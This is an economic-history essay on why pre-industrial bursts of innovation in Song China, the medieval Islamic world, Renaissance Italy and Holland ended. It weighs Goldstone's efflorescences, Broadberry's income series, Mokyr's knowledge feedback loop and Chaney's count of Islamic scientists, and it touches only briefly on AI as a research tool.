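# Why pre-industrial bursts of innovation stalled, and whether AI-driven innovation could stall too

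## What an efflorescence is, and three that ended

For most of recorded history, income per person hardly changed from one century to the next. Modern economic growth, in which income per person and population both rise generation after generation, began in Britain between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries (historians still argue about the date) and spread from there. Before then, Song China, the medieval Islamic world and the cities of Renaissance Italy each had a long burst of invention, science or prosperity, but none of these bursts turned into modern growth. Economic historians have long asked why they ended. AI systems now do a growing share of research work, so the answer also matters for judging whether a boom driven by AI would last.

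Such a burst is usually called an "efflorescence", a term from Jack Goldstone, a historical sociologist at George Mason University. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, defined it as a spurt in which population, living standards, towns and the underlying technique all rise over the same period. He rejected the division of economies into those growing in the modern way and those in a Malthusian trap, because a great many societies fitted neither group. In the trap, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, better harvests let more children survive, more people then share the same land, and income per person sinks back to where it began. As examples of societies that fitted neither group, Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, lists Athens under Pericles, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China, the caliphate at Baghdad, the Europe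 of the cathedral builders, Renaissance Italy and Golden Age Holland.

On his account, an efflorescence starts with a cluster of improvements in farming, shipping, energy or government that raise output per worker. Merchants then have more to trade, and the wider trade raises incomes further. For a few decades, income grows faster than population. Eventually everyone who can use the improvements has adopted them, no improvements of the same size follow, and population catches up.

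Holland has the best data. Between the 1540s and the 1590s, its income per person rose by about 56 per cent while its population rose by 37 per cent, a combination the Malthusian picture rules out. The share of services in the economy rose from 48 to 65 per cent in two decades. The structure of the economy then barely changed for two centuries, and in 1800–07 income per person was only 4.4 per cent higher than in the 1590s.

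If spurts like this were common, then pointing to one in England around 1700 explains little about what came later, and the one that lasted still needs explaining. Goldstone's 2002 explanation was that only Britain combined engines that turned fossil fuel into motion, science that relied on experiment, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who knew some of that science. He called it a "real puzzle" that England escaped decline when its economy had been following much the same pattern as that of Qing China (1644–1912). In *Max Weber is the Measure of the West*, the historical sociologist Ricardo Duchesne quotes this phrase to attack it, arguing that England's growth before 1830 looks slow only because national averages hide a break around 1760–70 in the few industries that first adopted the new machines. This is a fair objection to the parallel with China, but it does much less to weaken the claim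 that spurts were common.

### China, the Islamic world and Italy

Technology and commerce flourished in China under the Song dynasty, which ruled from 960 to 1279. In 1127 it lost the north, including its capital Kaifeng, to the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, and the court ruled the south until the Mongols completed their conquest. In *Economic Revolution*, the economist Edwards (2013) traces the beginnings of the economic growth to the late eighth century, before the dynasty began, when markets spread through the countryside, transport improved, regions began to specialise, and money and credit developed to support trade. The famous inventions followed. The state issued paper money in the 1020s, an artisan named Bi Sheng made movable type in the 1040s, and ironmasters turned to coal and coke. Edwards's figures show iron output per person tripling over the eleventh century, but he cautions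 against overstating iron's importance, because the works clustered in one part of a country of about 100 million people.

In the Islamic world the starting date is 750, when the Abbasid family took the caliphate; they founded Baghdad twelve years later. Science flourished. Scholars translated Greek, Persian and Indian works into Arabic and then went beyond them. Al-Khwarizmi, working in Baghdad in the early ninth century, wrote the treatise whose title gave us the word "algebra". Ibn al-Haytham, in eleventh-century Cairo, used experiments to show that we see by light entering the eye. The end has no clear date. The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, but astronomers were doing original work at Maragha, in Iran, soon afterwards, and historians who count scientists and their books disagree about when the decline set in. The region also had an economic boom. Goldstone's *Urbanization, Citizenship,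 and Economic Growth in the Long Run* reproduces a chart by the historian Bas van Bavel in which income per person in Abbasid Iraq rises to a peak and then falls.

The Italian case covers Venice, Florence, Genoa, Milan and their neighbours, from the commercial revival of the twelfth century to about 1600. Income, trade and art flourished together. Venice made luxury goods for export, Italian merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping (Luca Pacioli printed an account of it in Venice in 1494), and Florence finished its cathedral dome in 1436. By the fifteenth century, northern and central Italy had higher incomes than any sizeable country in Europe.

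Historians disagree about Italy's place in the longer story. In *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective*, Goldstone (2015) reviews a book by Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev, who treat the Venetian and Renaissance achievements as the peak of a preparatory phase in one long European rise. Goldstone compares the sequence of Italy, Holland and Stuart England to a merry-go-round, in which each leader caught up with the last one and took its place.

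Only the Chinese case fits his definition neatly. Islamic science consisted of books and discoveries, which can't be used to measure incomes. An efflorescence is supposed to combine rising incomes with rising population, but Italian incomes were high in the fifteenth century partly because the Black Death of 1348 had killed so many people that the survivors had more land and tools each. The label still works for all three as a loose name for a burst that ended, but it should not imply that they all ended for the same reason.

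### Growth from trade and growth from new technique

Part of Song China's growth needed no invention. A village might grow its own rice, weave its own cloth and fire its own pots, and do most of these jobs badly. When a canal reaches it, the village can specialise in silk and buy the rest, so output rises although nobody has learned a new technique. Economists call this Smithian growth, after Adam Smith, who argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise.

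The economist Morgan Kelly modeled how growth from trade can start suddenly in *The Dynamics of Smithian Growth* (1997). In the model, the economy stays split into isolated local markets as long as transport links are sparse. Once the links pass a critical density, the local markets start to merge into one and growth speeds up, because a road that would earlier have joined two hamlets may now join two whole provinces. Kelly used the model to test the standard view among historians of the Song that commerce drove the boom.

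The same reasoning may explain why growth of this kind runs out. Once the last province has joined the market, there are no more gains from joining. People stay richer than before, but growth stops unless it has another source.

The other source is new technique, meaning methods or machines that let people make more from the same labour and materials. Goldstone (2009), in *From Sociology and Economics to World History*, describes reading conference papers on merchants in ancient Mesopotamia, Roman Egypt and medieval Java and finding almost no difference in how they worked. All of them watched prices, costs and distant markets as closely as any investor in Genoa. The manufacturers who appeared after 1750 were different because they profited by producing goods more cheaply rather than by trading them more wisely. Goldstone claims that earlier societies did invent things, but in clusters separated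 by long gaps, and that most growth during those gaps came from trade.

Edwards instead distinguishes slow growth without science from fast growth with it, and he puts both Song China and England before 1850 in the first group. This is hard to reconcile with Goldstone's emphasis on science in the development of the British steam engine. It also complicates blaming the Chinese outcome on a lack of science, because in Edwards's view England went through its first industrial century without much help from science either.

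### Stall, reversal and sustained growth

"Ended" can mean two different things. In a stall, growth or invention slows to its old pace and the society keeps what it has already gained. In a reversal, income, output or scientific work falls back from a level already reached. Sustained growth is a rise in income per person that continues for generations and ends in neither. Take three invented countries, each with an income per person of 100 at the start:

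| Year | Stall | Reversal | Sustained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 152 | 120 | 225 |
| 150 | 150 | 104 | 338 |
| 200 | 153 | 101 | 506 |

In year 50, nobody could tell these countries apart. Real observers have had the same trouble. Goldstone remarks that even Adam Smith and Malthus, who lived in Britain on the eve of its takeoff, saw no sign of it.

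Goldstone and Stephen Broadberry, an economic historian at Oxford who helped build the income series they both use, also disagree about this distinction. Goldstone holds that an efflorescence usually had a "ratchet effect": growth stopped, but barring war, plague or the loss of major markets, incomes stayed at the new level for several generations. In a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) objects that the concept of an efflorescence lumps stalls together with reversals, and that if ratchets had been the norm, incomes would have trended upwards through most of history.

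Suppose a society had one efflorescence every three centuries, each raising income by half, and never lost the gains. After fifteen centuries its people would be more than seven times as rich. Nothing like that happened before 1800. Goldstone presents evidence that, over two thousand years, societies kept approaching an income ceiling of roughly 1,800 dollars a year in 1990 prices without going much past it, and that Renaissance Italians were about as rich as Italians under the early Roman Empire. If so, incomes must have fallen a long way in between.

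The two positions are closer than they sound, because Goldstone claims only that the gains lasted a century or two. Over a few generations Song China may look like a stall, but in Broadberry's series the gains are gone by 1800. Broadberry finds Britain and Holland unusual because, from the fourteenth century, their income per person seldom fell or fell only mildly. He calls such falls "shrinking".

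The definition of modern growth that Broadberry calls normal requires only that population and income per person rise at the same time. Edwards uses a similar test to conclude that Song China had modern economic growth, and sixteenth-century Holland would also pass. Because such a test includes booms that later ended, it cannot identify the one that did not, so "sustained" growth has to be defined partly by how long it lasts.

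### How historians estimate medieval incomes

No government in 1100 measured national income, so every figure for that time is a reconstruction. In one method, used for England, historians estimate the harvest from manor and farm accounts, subtract the grain used for seed and animal feed, and add the output of livestock, industry and services. They value the total at constant prices and divide it by the population, which is also an estimate.

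The other method starts from demand. It uses wages and prices to infer how much food people could have bought, and typically the share of people living in towns to infer how much the rest of the economy produced. Paolo Malanima built his Italian series this way. To compare countries, researchers then convert the results into "1990 international dollars", an imaginary currency meant to buy the same goods everywhere.

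Different methods can give very different results even where the records are good. For farm output per head in England between 1750 and 1800, Broadberry and his co-authors found a rise of 5.5 per cent, while three other reconstructions found falls of between 25 and 35 per cent. Goldstone favours the lower estimates, partly because Broadberry's figures imply that the British produced about 84 pounds of meat a head each year in the 1800s, slightly more than the beef and pork eaten per head in China in 2018. Broadberry replies that even if farm output per head did fall by a quarter, income per person still grew by 0.2 per cent a year, because farming was by then a small part of the economy. Goldstone gets the same rate from that assumption, but they disagree over whether such slow growth counts as modern growth.

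The evidence for eleventh-century China is much weaker. To compare its richest region with Italy or the Netherlands, Goldstone multiplies an estimate for all of China by 1.75, as Broadberry and two colleagues suggested. Broadberry says the ratio he applies to earlier centuries comes from the 1820s. So the figure of 1,706 dollars for the richest part of China in 1050 combines a national estimate of about 975 dollars with an assumption that regional gaps were the same as in the 1820s. Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien, two historians whom Goldstone cites, think such comparisons convey nothing useful.

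The obvious substitutes also have faults. Daily wages are hard to interpret unless we know who earned them and what else the family lived on. Heights varied by only a few centimetres across northern Europe for centuries, while incomes in poor and rich pre-industrial societies differed by a factor of three. Goldstone treats gaps of up to about 15 per cent between countries as no gap, which seems sensible, and the same caution should apply to changes over time. A doubling or halving of income is probably real, but a fall of a tenth could be a stall, a mild reversal or an error in the population count.

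### Four explanations

Explanations of why the bursts ended can go wrong in a way that Goldstone (2015) describes in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* Historians start from a known outcome, look for some earlier difference, and build a story to join the two. If China had industrialised first, he suggests, they would now be explaining how constant war had doomed Europe. Also, a feature of Song China that was already there during the boom cannot by itself explain why the boom stopped.

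Four explanations are the most debated. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that earlier inventors knew that their techniques worked but seldom knew why, and so ran out of ways to improve them. He received half of the 2025 economics prize for work that, according to the Nobel Prize (2025) summary, describes how science and its applications advance each other. Others blame rulers, clergy or guilds for closing off inquiry or suppressing inventions that threatened them. A third group, following the historian Mark Elvin, argues that in a crowded and efficient farm economy labour was so cheap, and the surplus so small, that machines did not pay. The fourth explanation is that violence and disease destroyed people, capital and markets faster than the survivors could replace them.

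## The view that the knowledge behind the inventions was too thin

Mokyr argues that no society before 1750 turned its inventions into sustained growth because inventors did not know why their techniques worked. There were many inventions by then. Europeans had the windmill, the printing press and the weight-driven clock, and the Chinese had invented even more. *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2025), an account of the work behind the prize, quotes his description of the pre-industrial economy as "a world of engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science".

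### Knowing how and knowing why

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is about how nature behaves. It includes science, but also a farmer's observation that planting beans restores a field's fertility, and even theories that later proved false. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing things, such as a recipe for porcelain. Mokyr uses the term "epistemic base" for the propositional knowledge that explains why a technique works.

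The base of knowledge behind an invention can be wide or narrow. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, repeats Mokyr's example of James Lind, the eighteenth-century physician who recommended citrus fruit against scurvy. Lind was right, but his advice rested on little more than the observation that it worked, because nobody knew about vitamin C. A ship's surgeon could hand out lemons but had no way to tell which other foods would work, or whether boiling the juice would spoil it.

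Not knowing why things work also makes it harder to recognise impossible projects. Inventors wasted effort on perpetual motion machines and on making gold from cheaper metals because they had no theory that ruled these out, and investors who couldn't tell a good project from a hopeless one had reason to avoid both. *When Knowledge Was Spread Around, So Was Prosperity*, an article on Mokyr's book, gives farming as an example of what broader knowledge makes possible: once scientists had discovered what nitrogen does for crops, they could develop synthetic fertiliser.

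Mokyr calls a radical new idea a "macroinvention" and the small improvements that follow it "microinventions". He thinks macroinventions come largely by luck, while people make microinventions in response to prices and profits. Before the Industrial Revolution, a macroinvention such as the windmill led to a limited run of improvements that soon hit diminishing returns. The technique then stalled, changing little until the next lucky macroinvention.

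### The feedback loop

Mokyr argues that growth could continue once the two kinds of knowledge began to advance each other. His favourite example is steam, which he discussed in an interview with Aventine, *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI* (2025).

In 1643 the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure, the weight of the air pressing on everything below it. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump, which showed that a vacuum can exist. Together with some knowledge of steam, these two facts are enough to design an engine. When steam in a cylinder is cooled until it turns back into water, it leaves a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushes the piston in. Denis Papin built model engines, and by 1712 Thomas Newcomen had a full-sized one pumping water out of a mine.

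So far, science had helped technique. In the next century, technique helped science. Engineers were arguing over whether high-pressure engines performed better than low-pressure ones, and the French engineer Sadi Carnot, who took up the general question in 1824, worked out that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it runs between. In modern notation,

$$\text{maximum efficiency} = 1 - \frac{T_{cold}}{T_{hot}},$$

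with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C can turn at most 19 per cent of its heat into work, however well its maker fits the piston. James Joule and Rudolf Clausius helped turn such results into the science of thermodynamics. Rudolf Diesel, who understood that science, then used it to design an engine that runs far hotter, because it compresses air until the air ignites the fuel. Mokyr's verdict is that science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science.

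Mokyr also thinks a loop of this kind may never settle down. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), he describes it as a positive feedback loop that "possibly diverges". Whether it diverges depends on how many further inventions each one leads to. Suppose each invention prompts enough new science to produce, on average, *r* further inventions. A lucky burst of ten inventions then leads to 10*r* more, then 10*r*², and so on. The total levels off at 20 if *r* is 0.5 and at 100 if *r* is 0.9, but it grows without limit if *r* is 1 or more.

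On this reading, an efflorescence is a burst with *r* below 1. It can be long and impressive and still end without anything having gone wrong. A thin knowledge base can be there from the start and still cause the stop, because the burst uses up the inventions that the base makes possible. This answers the objection to Mokyr that a feature already present during a boom cannot explain why the boom stopped.

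Technique raises *r* partly by supplying new instruments. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister published a microscope lens that removed the blur and false colours of earlier ones, and biologists could then see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography later helped to reveal the structure of DNA, and Mokyr's list of present-day research tools includes better telescopes and AI. He argues that science keeps bringing harder inventions within reach, in reply to pessimists who say that the easy ones have already been made.

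A loop also needs people to carry knowledge between its two halves. Mokyr calls the movement that supplied them the "Industrial Enlightenment". From the late seventeenth century, European writers surveyed what craftsmen did and published the best methods, natural philosophers tried to explain those methods, and learned societies brought craftsmen and philosophers together. Britain, he argues, also had an unusually large supply of mechanics, millwrights and instrument makers who could read a drawing and build a working device from it.

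### Song technique, Islamic science and Italian mechanics

Song China fits the theory best. Its technicians had gunpowder, the compass, porcelain and blast furnaces, and good methods spread quickly through its markets, but they couldn't explain why those methods worked. A gunpowder maker knew which proportions of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal burned well, but had no chemistry that would lead him to a better explosive. Ironmasters who switched to coke had no theory of what carbon or sulphur does to iron. The Academy's account adds that China never developed a system of formal logic, and that its clockmaking and shipbuilding went backwards. The loss of the clock suggests that some Song knowledge was also thin in the sense that very few people had it, though most farming and textile techniques were more widely known.

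Islamic scholars had the opposite mix. They knew a great deal about astronomy, mathematics, medicine and optics, but it is unclear whether any of this knowledge reached workshops. Égert (2026), in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon*, groups the Islamic golden age with Song China as bursts of innovation that did not become self-sustaining, and blames missing links between new understanding and the incentives to use it. Clearly no takeoff followed, but showing that missing links were the reason is much harder and would take evidence about particular trades.

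In optics, for example, theory and lens-making in Europe contributed little to each other for three centuries. Ibn al-Haytham's work on sight was available in Latin by the early thirteenth century, and Italian craftsmen were making spectacles by the end of that century, but they seem to have found the right lenses by trial. No one properly explained how a lens corrects sight until Johannes Kepler did so in 1604.

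According to the Academy's account, technical manuals multiplied in Renaissance Italy, but theorists and practitioners stayed far apart, and a shortage of skilled mechanics left most of Leonardo da Vinci's machines on paper. I find this the least convincing of the three applications. A country that built the Florence dome and ran water-powered silk-throwing machines was not obviously short of mechanics. Torricelli's discovery, the first link in Mokyr's own chain, was also Italian, so Italy had the science, and a thin base cannot easily explain why other people built the engine. It might explain why Italian industry had so few new products to sell when foreign competition arrived.

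Mokyr's case is stronger for the Dutch, whose economy barely changed for two centuries after its golden age. They had high literacy, open markets and some of the best technology in Europe, so most of the rival explanations are weaker there. He argues that their techniques were clever but relied on artisans' experience, and that the already weak connection between makers and natural philosophers weakened further in the eighteenth century.

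He also gives a cultural reason why knowledge was thin. He told Aventine that most societies have too much respect for the wisdom of the dead, as medieval Europe had for Aristotle, Muslim societies for the Quran and the Song for Confucius. At some point, he says, Europeans became disrespectful. He thinks progress takes enough arrogance to claim that "the way my grandfather did it is completely mistaken". In *A Culture of Growth* (2016) he credits much of the change to Francis Bacon, who argued that people should gather knowledge systematically and put it to use, and to Isaac Newton, whose success made Bacon's programme look credible.

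This is a very broad description of three civilisations. Ibn al-Haytham wrote a book of objections to Ptolemy, the great authority in astronomy. The Europeans who did break through could be stubborn too. James Watt, for example, refused to accept that high-pressure steam engines were workable. People's habit of deferring to authority probably matters less than whether authorities have the power to enforce it, and Watt could not stop other engineers from building the engines he disliked.

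### Learning from experience and learning from experiment

The economist Lin (1995) makes a related argument about China in *The Needham Puzzle*. The puzzle is named after Joseph Needham, the historian who documented China's early inventions and asked why a country so far ahead had fallen behind. Lin answers that inventions came from experience before modern times but now come mainly from experiment guided by science. He rejects the alternative explanation that cheap labour made machines pointless.

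In Lin's model, every attempt to improve a technique is a random draw from a range of possible results. A draw counts as an invention if it beats the best technique in use. More people make more draws, so a country with a hundred million farmers and artisans will find good techniques sooner than a country with five million. Lin thinks this is why China led for so long.

The same set-up shows why invention slows. As long as the range of possible results stays the same, the tenth draw has a one in ten chance of beating the previous nine, and the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance of beating all those before it. Counting the first draw as an improvement, ten draws yield about three improvements on average, a hundred yield about five, and a thousand yield seven or eight.

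Science raises the average quality of attempts at invention, so each attempt is more likely to succeed. Suppose the results follow a bell curve and the best existing technique lies three standard deviations above the average. About one attempt in 740 will beat it. If better theory raises the average by one standard deviation, about one in 44 will. A country with good science can therefore overtake a much larger one without it.

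Population explains less of the stall than Lin's summary suggests. His own table puts China's population at 121 million in 1109, 60 million in 1391 and 200 million in 1592. The halving fits a slowdown in the fourteenth century. But by 1592 China had far more people who could invent by trial and error than under the Song, and invention did not return to its old pace. Lin could reply that trial and error had by then found most of what it could, which is reasonable and agrees with Mokyr. The important question is then why Chinese inventors did not switch to experiment, and population size does not explain that.

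### A threshold for knowledge

If the loop needs *r* to reach 1, there should be some stock of knowledge at which bursts stop dying out. Monteiro and Pereira (2007) tried to build this threshold into a model of the whole economy in a conference draft, *From Growth Spurts to Sustained Growth*. They first plotted real wages against population for a range of European and Asian economies. Before the nineteenth century, wages generally fell as population rose, but there were exceptions lasting a few decades. In Florence, for example, wages and population rose together for much of the fifteenth century.

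In their model, families need a minimum amount of food, choose how many children to have, and work a fixed amount of land. Below the threshold, new technology is basic, like a better plough, and raises the productivity of labour and land in the same proportion. People eat better for a while, but then the population grows until they eat no better than before, which is the Malthusian trap. Above the threshold, new technology favours one input over the other, for instance by replacing labour with machines, and living standards can rise permanently.

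Monteiro and Pereira's model has two weaknesses. First, they assume that technology changes character at the threshold, so the model shows what would follow from the change but not why it would happen. Second, their equations don't match their explanation. They write that a spurt becomes permanent when knowledge reaches a critical mass, but in the equations technology depends on population, on the grounds that ideas spread faster among more people. Taken literally, the equations would put China over the threshold long before England, which had only a few per cent of China's population when it industrialised.

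The model is still useful for stating the view precisely. It allows spurts before the threshold to be real, with rising wages and new techniques. The model would be more persuasive if someone could measure the stock of knowledge separately from population. Literacy is the obvious measure to try, and Monteiro and Pereira report that British literacy rose from about 10 per cent in 1500 to 52 per cent in 1800. But Sweden reached 85 per cent and industrialised late. Mokyr answers that the average matters less than the number of exceptionally skilled people.

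### Did British inventors know any better?

The most damaging objection is that the first industrial inventions also owed little to science. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the textile machines contained "no principles, materials or processes that would have puzzled Archimedes". When Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, he knew no more metallurgy than a Song ironmaster, and chemists only worked out in the 1780s that carbon makes the difference between iron and steel. Nuvolari reports that historians long agreed that science made a substantial contribution to invention only after about 1850. Edwards follows that tradition in grouping Song China with early industrial England.

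Mokyr largely accepts the facts. His first reply is that useful knowledge includes much more than science. His example of the new approach is John Smeaton, an engineer who built scale models of waterwheels, varied one feature at a time and measured the results. Smeaton cared much more about which wheel worked best than about why. Song artisans could have done the same without any physics, so if this reply is right, the crucial difference was this method of testing.

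His second reply, which I think is the better one, is about timing. Mokyr's argument requires only that science kept the Industrial Revolution going, since societies had started bursts of innovation before. On his account, the decisive period was the early nineteenth century, when earlier bursts would have been fading but the loop had become strong enough to sustain this one. By about 1870, science-based knowledge was influencing almost every branch of industry. On this view, Darby could have been as ignorant as the Song ironmasters. The important difference is that chemists were studying British iron within a century, which did not happen with Song iron.

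This view still risks relying on hindsight, and the wide definition of useful knowledge increases that risk. If merely noticing that something works counts as a knowledge base, every technique has one, and it is tempting to call the base thin whenever the technique stopped improving. Sivin (1982), in *Why the Scientific Revolution Did Not Take Place in China*, similarly complained that Needham's question leads historians to look for the causes of something that did not happen.

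Economists can avoid this problem by measuring knowledge separately from the outcome, and some have done so for Europe. Nuvolari cites work by James Dowey, who counted learned societies, libraries and mechanics' institutes in each British county and found that they were an important determinant of how much people there invented. Another study used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* to measure the knowledge elite in each part of France, and its results also support Mokyr. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, had complained that Mokyr's richly detailed narrative was a step back from testable history, and these studies are a fair answer to him. But they compare places within countries that were all taking part in the Enlightenment. They show that access to knowledge mattered there, which makes it more plausible that it mattered in Kaifeng or Baghdad, but they cannot show that a lack of it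 ended the boom in either city.

Even if the knowledge was too thin, that doesn't explain why it deepened in Europe and not elsewhere. Nuvolari describes this as the objection that Mokyr merely pushes the explanation one step back. Mokyr responds in *A Culture of Growth* that Europe was divided into many states but had a single community of scholars who wrote to each other across borders, so a thinker whom one ruler silenced could publish under another. He argues that China offered no such escape because the court controlled too much of the country's technical and intellectual life, so his account here depends on a claim about political power.

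## The view that rulers and religious elites closed off inquiry

Other historians attribute the stalls more to power than to knowledge. A new idea may eventually make most people better off, but it usually hurts some people first, and those who stand to lose will block it if they can. In the seventeenth century, several German cities banned the ribbon loom, which let one worker weave many ribbons at once, because ribbon makers feared losing their livelihoods.

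New ideas can threaten authority as well as income. Europeans had been printing books for more than 250 years when Ibrahim Müteferrika asked the Ottoman government in 1727 for permission to run a press with movable Arabic type. Solomon (2022) reports in *Arabic Science in Decline?* that the economist Jared Rubin attributes the delay to the sultans' reliance on religious leaders to persuade people that their rule was legitimate. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that the fear of losing power does more harm than the fear of losing income. A ruler who loses only income to a new technology can tax the people who gain from it, but a ruler who might lose power has no way to make the next rulers keep a promise to compensate him.

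The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no country had stayed very inventive for more than a historically short time. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and explained it politically. Each burst of invention creates people who own the new machines, practise the new skills or teach the new doctrine, and they lose out if further invention makes these obsolete. Sooner or later they win over the government, and invention stops in that country. It can still continue in a neighbouring country if the government there tolerates it, an escape that Mokyr thinks Europe had and China lacked. For example, after the Inquisition silenced Galileo, a printer in Leiden published his last book.

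If each government has an even chance of being hostile to new ideas in a given century, a continent under a single government is closed to them half the time. With five governments, the chance that all are hostile at once is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, and with ten it is about 0.1 per cent. But this assumes that each government decides independently. If the same doctrine or kind of school spreads between states, ten states may protect innovators hardly better than one.

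The medieval Islamic world is a good test because it was politically divided when its science is supposed to have declined. Chaney (2016), in an early version of the study described below, notes that the caliphs in Baghdad generally controlled no territory after 945. An astronomer who fell out with one dynasty could try another, so under the simple version of Cardwell's law, Islamic science should have been fairly safe.

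### From government offices to colleges of law

Chaney (2023), in *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, argues that scientific inquiry in the Islamic world was not safe because religious scholars gained power in one region after another. He thinks much of the science started in government offices.

In *Islamic Science and the Making of the European Renaissance* (2009), George Saliba, a historian of Arabic science at Columbia University, suggests how that might have happened. The early caliphs inherited officials who worked in Greek and Persian. Around 700 the caliph Abd al-Malik made Arabic the language of administration, and many of these officials lost their posts. Saliba suggests that the next generation regained positions at court by mastering harder subjects and serving as the caliph's physician or astronomer. In his account, they had the Greek texts translated because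 the knowledge got them jobs. Chaney agrees that officials were among the main supporters of science, because algebra and trigonometry helped with their work and a government that valued reason had less need to defer to religious scholars.

The scholars he calls conservative based their authority on the sayings and deeds attributed to the Prophet. Their rivals held that human reason could judge religious claims, which made those scholars less necessary. In 833 the caliph began an inquisition, the *mihna*, to force the conservatives to conform, but by 851 it had failed. During the Sunni Revival of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, Sunni dynasties took over much of the region, and the conservatives became more influential than their rivals.

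Its best-known institution was the madrasa, an endowed college of Islamic law and religion. A founder set aside property whose income paid for teachers and students, and his terms were permanent. Candidates for its salaried posts generally had to specialise in religious subjects first. As the secular bureaucracy shrank, talented young men therefore had more to gain from law and less from astronomy. Chaney (2016) describes this as talented people choosing better-rewarded fields, which would have lowered the number and quality of scientific works without anyone banning them.

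Chaney also makes the stronger claim that religious leaders deliberately restricted science because it weakened their hold on believers. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, complained that most people who studied mathematics lost their religion. His complaint supports the claim about motive, but Chaney concedes that motives are hard to establish from his data.

### Chaney's count of scientists

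To find out whether science declined, Chaney gathered data on 42,748 authors from modern library catalogues, 31 biographical dictionaries compiled by Muslim scholars, and a database of scholars in Islamic Spain. Of these, 31,888 died between 800 and 1500, which he estimates is about 40 per cent of all authors working in the Islamic world in that period. For each author, he recorded whether the sources mention scientific work, a post in a madrasa, a government job or a title that marks religious authority.

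| Century of death | Authors | Scientists (%) | Secular officials (%) | Madrasa affiliation (%) | Religious title (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800s | 2,861 | 3.50 | 3.01 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| 900s | 5,282 | 3.99 | 5.15 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 1000s | 6,540 | 2.97 | 8.18 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| 1100s | 5,242 | 2.71 | 5.99 | 1.62 | 8.53 |
| 1200s | 5,437 | 2.96 | 3.31 | 2.91 | 33.29 |
| 1300s | 3,727 | 2.01 | 1.56 | 7.81 | 42.83 |
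| 1400s | 2,799 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 7.22 | 46.05 |

The share of scientists fell by more than half between the 900s and the 1400s, to about 1.7 per cent by Chaney's regression estimates. Over the same period secular officials almost vanished and religious titles became common. Authors whose version of Islam the conservatives considered deviant fell from about 4 per cent in the 1000s to almost none. This fits Chaney's argument in *Islam and human capital formation* that religious diversity and tolerance restrained conservatives for hundreds of years.

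The steps in between fit the theory less well. The share of scientists dropped by a quarter among authors who died in the 1000s, when hardly any author had a madrasa post and the share of officials was at its peak. The share of scientists then stayed at just under 3 per cent for three centuries, while the share of authors with religious titles rose from 1 per cent to 33. If religious scholars were driving out science, most of the decline should have come in those centuries. Chaney points out that madrasas took time to build and staff, and he dates the Revival's beginnings to the start of the eleventh century, before most madrasas existed. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test.

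Chaney uses geography to argue that invasion did not cause the decline. In Egypt and the lands east of it, the share of scientists fell in the eleventh century, long before the Mongols arrived. In the west, from the twelfth century, Christian armies were taking territory, but the share did not fall significantly until the fifteenth. Madrasas spread from east to west, reaching much of North Africa in the thirteenth century and Islamic Spain in the fourteenth. Chaney also compared 80 cities before and after each got its first madrasa. The share of scientists did not change significantly before then, and it fell afterwards.

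This is good evidence that the Mongols did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that they had little to do with it. In the east, Chaney's regressions estimate that scientists made up 5.0 per cent of authors before 1000, between 3.5 and 3.9 per cent for the next three centuries, and then 2.5 and 2.2 per cent. More than half of the fall came after the Mongol conquests, and he acknowledges that they may have made the decline worse. The western half of the argument is weak too. The share of authors there with recorded madrasa posts stayed below 1 per cent throughout, and by the fifteenth century Granada was all that remained of Islamic Spain.

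He also tests other explanations. If people had simply become more devout, biographers should have noted unusual piety more often, but they noted it less. He uses the number of authors who died each year as a rough measure of prosperity, because it tracks the growth of cities, and it did not fall significantly outside the west. By that measure, science declined without an economic decline, which is what one would expect if Islamic science had little contact with workshops. So even a correct account of why the science declined may explain little about incomes.

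### The case against a medieval decline

Saliba (1999) thinks there was no medieval decline to explain, at least in astronomy. *Seeking the Origins of Modern Science?* reviews a book by the sociologist Toby Huff, who dated the decline to the end of the thirteenth century and blamed religion. Saliba replies that the most original astronomy came later, and that religious men wrote most of it.

The astronomers were trying to fix a flaw in Ptolemy's system. Ptolemy had planets move at a steady rate around a point that was not the centre of their spheres, but a solid sphere cannot rotate that way. From the thirteenth century, astronomers at Maragha and later in Damascus found ways to avoid the problem. In one, a circle rolls inside another twice as wide, so that a point on the smaller circle moves back and forth along a straight line. Ibn al-Shatir (d. 1375), the timekeeper of the great mosque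 in Damascus, used such methods to build a model of the Moon's motion that is mathematically the same as the one Copernicus later published. Saliba considers al-Khafri (d. 1550), a religious scholar, an even more sophisticated astronomer.

He also thinks Islam gave people reasons to do astronomy. The time of the afternoon prayer depended on the length of a person's shadow, and a rule that worked in Mecca failed on many days of the year in Damascus. Worshippers also had to face Mecca, and finding its direction from a distant city requires spherical trigonometry. Saliba tells his students in New York that Mecca lies to the north-east, although a flat map suggests the south-east.

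He defines decline as a civilisation starting to consume scientific ideas instead of producing them, and he dates it to the later sixteenth century. By then trade had moved to the Atlantic, and merchants no longer had to pay taxes in Muslim ports. European princes spent some of their new wealth on academies. So his explanation is economic and concerns Europe's rise more than anything religious scholars did.

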